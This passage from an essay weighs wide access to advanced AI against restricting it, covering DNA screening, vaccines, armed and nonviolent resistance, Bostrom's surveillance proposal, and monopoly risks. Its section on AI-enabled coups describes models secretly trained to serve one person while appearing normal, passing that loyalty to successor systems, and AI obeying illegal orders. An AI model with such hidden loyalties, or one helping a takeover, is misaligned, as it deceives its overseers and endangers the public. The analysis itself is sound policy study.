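Jetelina also writes that AI speeds up reading, design and planning, but somebody still has to grow and handle dangerous organisms, and she expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. She adds that viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious, because one that quickly kills its host has less time to spread. Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had published an experiment in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish.

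The need for physical work is the stronger of Jetelina's points, although it will weaken as laboratories become more automated. The trade-off between deadliness and spread is only a tendency. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten people it infected and still spread around the world for centuries. Covid-19 showed that a far less deadly disease can also cause a catastrophe. Past false alarms, like the missing trend that Hanson pointed to, are weak evidence about tools that didn't exist at the time.

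### Vaccines, filters and screened DNA

Since societies can't rely on punishment to deter attacks, they have to prevent them in other ways or limit the damage. Vaccines are the most familiar defence, but they take time to test and manufacture. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators authorised the first vaccines only in December, after testing and a manufacturing effort that cost the American government more than $10 billion. By the end of 2021, the pandemic had killed nearly 15 million people, according to the World Health Organization.

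Health agencies and vaccine makers now hope to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But if cases double every week, one case becomes about 16,000 in those 14 weeks. At that rate, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means health workers start with a quarter as many cases. Testing sewage or air travellers can provide this early warning, but governments have to keep paying for it in years when it finds nothing.

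Cleaner air reduces infections even when nobody has had warning of an outbreak or identified the germ. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others, and better ventilation and filtration prevent 40 per cent of those infections. The number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each person would have infected three others, the number falls only to 1.8 and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. The equipment is simple, and putting a $200 filter in each of three million classrooms would cost $600 million, plus electricity and replacements. But people also catch diseases in homes, buses and offices, so a country would need years to cover most of the places where infections happen.

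Companies that make DNA to order can help stop an attack before it begins by screening who is buying it and whether the sequence is dangerous. Howard preferred this kind of control on materials to controls on computers, and Zuckerberg relies on it in his exception for biology. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) estimated that governments could make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA for about $500 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

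But screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds gaps in the American rules on both DNA orders and risky research. Screening systems also have to keep improving, because many check for similarity to known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that resemble those threats less.

Wide access to biological AI would speed up some of this work. Researchers used AI models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would change and to help design vaccines. But design was already the quickest part of making a vaccine. Testing it on people, manufacturing billions of doses and delivering them took most of the time, and giving everyone a better design tool wouldn't shorten those stages much. Software repair has similar bottlenecks, but a software company can send a finished repair to every user in a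 day.

Only thousands or perhaps millions of people develop vaccines and tests, so AI developers could also give them strong tools without giving the same tools to everyone. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because software can't reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher's request from a weapons researcher's. As with vetted access to cyber models, such a programme could leave out people who need it and would cover only the companies that join. According to a survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools that its researchers classified as potentially dangerous were already fully open-source.

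The case for giving everyone defences against biological weapons is much stronger than the case for giving everyone biological design tools. A home test lets people find out whether they are infectious, and a good mask protects its wearer without endangering anyone else. Both are more useful when more people have them, and both work even if nobody finds the attacker.

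## Whether restricting access creates a worse danger

A rule that keeps dangerous biology away from most people leaves it with a few laboratories and the government that enforces the rule. Advocates of wide access fear that similar restrictions on something as useful as AI would eventually produce a ruler nobody could resist. Zuckerberg's warning about absolute power is a recent example. This fear is the strongest part of their case, because it requires them to show only that wide access is safer than a monopoly.

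### Spears against bullies

The oldest evidence that widely held weapons restrain the powerful comes from hunter-gatherers. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why so many foraging bands have no boss when chimpanzees and gorillas do. He concluded that humans share the apes' drive to dominate but also resent being dominated. The weaker members of a band join forces to keep down anyone who tries to rule, an arrangement Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy.

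Weapons made killing much easier. Several male chimpanzees need ten to twenty minutes to kill one stranger, while a hunter with a weapon can kill a stronger man from a distance or while the man sleeps. Boehm retells a case that the ethnographer Richard Lee recorded among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man named /Twi had killed three people, and the community ambushed him in daylight. All the men shot poisoned arrows at him until "he looked like a porcupine", and after he died the women and men stabbed his body with spears. Since everyone took part, his relatives couldn't single out one killer for revenge.

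*Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* goes further than Boehm and traces early equality to a "balance of deterrence" among people with clubs, sticks and stones. The !Kung cases only partly fit this. The whole band acted together to stop /Twi with their weapons, but he had already killed three times. In another of Lee's cases, two armed men quarrelled over a wife, their relatives joined in, and one man's father died. The dead man's side later killed an older man in return.

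In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) doubts that weapons were decisive. The earliest signs that humans were becoming less aggressive date from about 300,000 years ago. People already had good spears 400,000 years ago, and the first known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old, so no new weapon appeared at the right time. Wrangham thinks the crucial change was language good enough to plan a killing in secret, before the victim could gather allies. If he is right, private conversation threatens rulers more than weapons do, and a government that could overhear every conversation might be safe even from an armed population.

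Foragers may also be equal for other reasons. *The economics of early inequality* lists seven reasons in all, including that the means of violence are widely available, that foragers store little food, and that they own little property. Between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, societies with hereditary elites and then the first states arose in the Near East. People there still had spears and bows, so weapons alone weren't enough to prevent hierarchy.

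Some researchers question whether our ancestors were so equal. Singh and Glowacki's *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022) challenges the common belief that nearly everyone lived in small egalitarian bands until farming began. Wengrow and Graeber's *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* proposes that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. According to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, people in many small societies are equal only to others of the same sex and similar age. Boehm's cases still show that a few dozen armed people who know one another can remove a bully, but a modern ruler has guards and an army, and most of his subjects have never met.

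### Armed citizens and tyrants

James Madison applied a similar idea to a whole country in *The Federalist* No. 46 (1788). He calculated that a tyrannical federal government could raise an army of at most 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million armed citizens. He also expected the state governments to organise these citizens and appoint their officers.

Armed citizens have sometimes defeated corrupt officials. In August 1946, war veterans in Athens, Tennessee, besieged the jail to which the sheriff's deputies had taken the ballot boxes, and their candidates took office after an honest count. But in November 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, forced an elected biracial city government to resign and killed many Black residents, and no higher authority reversed the coup. Weapons helped both groups, so the effect of arming citizens depends on which citizens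 are better organised and what they want.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. A country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful violent one.

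Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to the number of people who take part. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members and the average violent one about 50,000, because parents, pensioners and people with jobs can join a strike much more easily than a guerrilla army. Soldiers are also more likely to know someone on the other side when the crowd is large. In October 2000, when crowds stormed the Serbian parliament, most police ignored orders to use force, and Slobodan Milošević lost power.

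One objection is that people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed, so violent campaigns may face harsher governments. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences between regimes and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but they couldn't measure everything that makes people choose violence. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also included riots. And the study compares methods of resistance, not armed and unarmed societies, so it can't rule out that some governments behave better because their citizens own guns.

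Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns since 2010 succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. She points to smaller crowds, too much reliance on street protests, and governments that have learned to divide and discredit their opponents.

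### Rulers who need fewer people

Milošević fell because he needed the police to obey him and they did not. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free rulers from that need, and describe three ways this could happen.

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
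- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to behave normally. If that model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, perhaps to systems that an army later buys.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has the only AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can run millions of copies of it.

A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose that each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and that one exposure is enough to stop it. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, but one that needs 20 has an 82 per cent chance. AI could therefore make coups much easier by replacing most of the people who could refuse to take part, without replacing a whole army.

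Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments funded by oil often neglect their people because they don't depend on taxing productive workers. Drago and Laine fear that AI will have the same effect everywhere. If machines do most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to educate people, pay them or listen to them. Strikes, one of the main tools of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied, would also lose their force.

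Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, put much of the money into a public fund. That supports Drago and Laine's proposal to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power. They also propose technical defences against catastrophe and AI tools that make individuals more productive instead of replacing them.

Both works are about systems that don't fully exist yet. A ruler who wants to break up a crowd will need people to do it until robots can replace them, and that need restrains rulers. AI could weaken this restraint sooner for finding and tracking opponents, which takes much less physical work.

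### Whether wide access would prevent a takeover

Wide access would help most against the third route. If opposition parties, courts and journalists had AI as good as the plotters', they could search public records for signs of a plot, defend their own computers and organise a response. Wide access would do little against the first route, since a citizen with a good AI model can't change whom the army's robots obey.

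The form of access matters too, because a government planning a coup could order AI companies to cut off its opponents. Egypt's government shut down almost the whole country's internet for five days during the protests of 2011, though President Mubarak still lost power two weeks later. Models that opponents had already downloaded would keep working during a cutoff. Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders check it for secret loyalties, although they might miss one that its maker had hidden well.

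But people need computers to run a model. Suppose a government has 100,000 AI chips that each run 50 copies, and 10,000 of its opponents each run one copy of the same model at home. The government then has five million agents to its opponents' 10,000, an advantage of 500 to one. In Madison's comparison, the citizens outnumbered the army by about 17 to one. Howard hoped that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train their own models. That might work in peacetime, but a government that controls the network and the electricity could interrupt it in a crisis.

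Downloadable models would therefore make a takeover harder to hide and opponents harder to silence, but wouldn't put citizens on equal terms with a government. People plotting a takeover could also use the models, including plotters outside the government.

### Watching everyone, or watching one another

In an August 2026 interview, Altman warned that people frightened by AI might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave control of it to a few. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) adds that OpenAI's strongest models remain closed. Bostrom's proposed remedy for the vulnerable world hypothesis is the clearest example of the trade Altman described.

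Bostrom thinks that only a combination of two things would protect civilisation against most of the possible black balls. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a system he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI watches the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

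The other is global governance strong enough to make every state take part. A single country that refused, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, could shelter someone who went on to kill billions. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory enforce participation, whether or not others thought it legitimate.

Even an accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people worldwide, or a hundred for every plotter.

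Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life, and that a bad world government might never let anyone try a better system. He adds that AI police could free rulers from the fear of revolt. Building the system but leaving it switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever came to power later could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

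Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could avoid the dangerous branches of research without watching everyone. This might reduce the need for surveillance, but someone intent on destruction could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), proposes a different answer to surveillance, letting everyone watch everyone else, including the authorities. He compares society to a restaurant. Diners could easily eavesdrop on other tables but rarely do, because people would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, diners could listen unseen. Brin concludes that privacy is safest when people can catch those who invade it.

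Schneier's *Privacy and Power* objects that mutual disclosure doesn't help both sides equally when one has more power. A patient gains nothing by asking the doctor to undress too. A police officer who learns a driver's secrets can arrest the driver, who has no such power over the officer. Brin replies that citizens can gain power by joining campaign groups and setting elites against each other, for example regulators against companies. He also says judges keep dismissing cases against people who filmed the police.

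His example depends on those judges. In May 2020 a teenager's video of George Floyd's death contradicted the first police account and helped to convict the officer who killed him. The same video would have achieved much less in a country whose courts obeyed the police. Mutual surveillance therefore strengthens a free society more reliably than it creates one. It is also a poor defence against the lone attackers Bostrom fears, because nobody else sees a person designing a germ at home. To catch that person, neighbours would need to see inside the house, which would put everyone under nearly as much surveillance as in the Panopticon.

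### Choosing between a monopoly and access for all

The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes a monopoly as given and considers how bad it would be. It assumes that superintelligent AI will make cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, and that deterrence fails as the number of owners grows. The only protection would then be to stop others from getting such AI. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China do this together and let everyone else use AI with the dangerous abilities removed.

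It then argues that most people might still live well. AI would produce so much wealth that a few kind rulers could support everybody at little cost. If crueller rulers tried to stop them, the kind ones could threaten to retaliate with the same weapons, much as North Korea's nuclear bombs deter the far stronger United States.

A critic in the comments replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that in many people it is stronger than kindness. North Korea's bomb protects a government that its citizens have no means to threaten. The critic thinks ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and welcomes cheap offensive weapons because they let the weak harm the strong. The critic doubts that a small group could ever defeat the strongest states, since bioweapons are slow and drones can stop other drones.

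The reply about North Korea is convincing, because a balance among rulers protects their subjects only if some rulers care about them. The argument from the history of firearms is less convincing, because China had gunpowder by the ninth century but kept its emperors until 1912, and many European democracies have far fewer guns than the United States. The critic's last claim matters most, because a small group doesn't have to defeat an army to kill a large part of the population, and a weapon that can do that threatens the weak at least as much as the strong.

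Small risks add up under a monopoly, as they do among many actors, because rulers succeed one another. If a new leader takes over every ten years and each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant in a century is about 40 per cent, and a tyrant with complete control might never lose power.

The table compares this monopoly with two guesses about wide access. It assumes that the monopoly prevents every catastrophe, which is generous, and that tyranny and catastrophe are both permanent.

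| Yearly risk of catastrophe under wide access | Risk over a century | Monopoly is better if tyranny is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | less than 1.6 times as bad as catastrophe |
| 0.1% | 10% | less than about a quarter as bad |

Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe should therefore prefer the monopoly in the first case and wide access in the second. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a factor of ten, so neither side can claim the comparison obviously favours it.

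### Arrangements in between

A society could limit a dangerous capability to several competing holders, such as a handful of companies or states, rather than giving it to one owner or to everyone. A plotter in one of them would then face equally capable rivals, and customers could leave a company that abused its position. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several parts of government. However, each extra holder adds to the risk of an irreversible mistake, and the holders might cooperate against everyone else.

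Governments could instead license users, as they do with explosives and aircraft. Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. He warns that such measures protect only against dangers somebody has foreseen. Licensed users would also lose their anonymity and depend partly on officials, who can refuse the people who most need protection. In 1956, after a bomb damaged Martin Luther King's home, Alabama authorities refused him a permit to carry a concealed gun. Clear rules and a right of appeal would reduce this kind of abuse, as would staged release, which ends the restriction on a set date.

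Licensing AI developers is harder to enforce than licensing laboratories, because ordinary computers can run and help train models. Strict enforcement could therefore mean policing personal computers, which Howard opposes. He would instead require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. A disclosure rule protects privacy but is much less likely to stop someone who breaks the law in secret.

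If only a few people or organizations hold a capability, someone needs to oversee them. Legislatures can demand records, inspectors can test the systems, and the law can require several bodies to approve the most dangerous uses. Suppose three independent bodies must all agree, and each would wrongly approve an abuse one time in ten. All three would approve it only one time in a thousand. But if each would also wrongly block a justified emergency request one time in ten, at least one would block it 27 per cent of the time. Requiring several approvals can therefore delay an emergency response, which matters if an attack is already under way.

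It also gives up some secrecy, and governments resist that. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance received more than 33,000 requests and refused about a dozen. The government's defenders point out that the court often had requests changed first. But the court also secretly approved the collection of records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked the order in 2013. In *Snooping vs. privacy*, Brin concluded that the authorities may watch as long as citizens can watch them and strictly limit what they do. The three bodies in the example would be much weaker if one president appointed them all, and outsiders would need to see how the bodies made decisions to discover that they were no longer independent.
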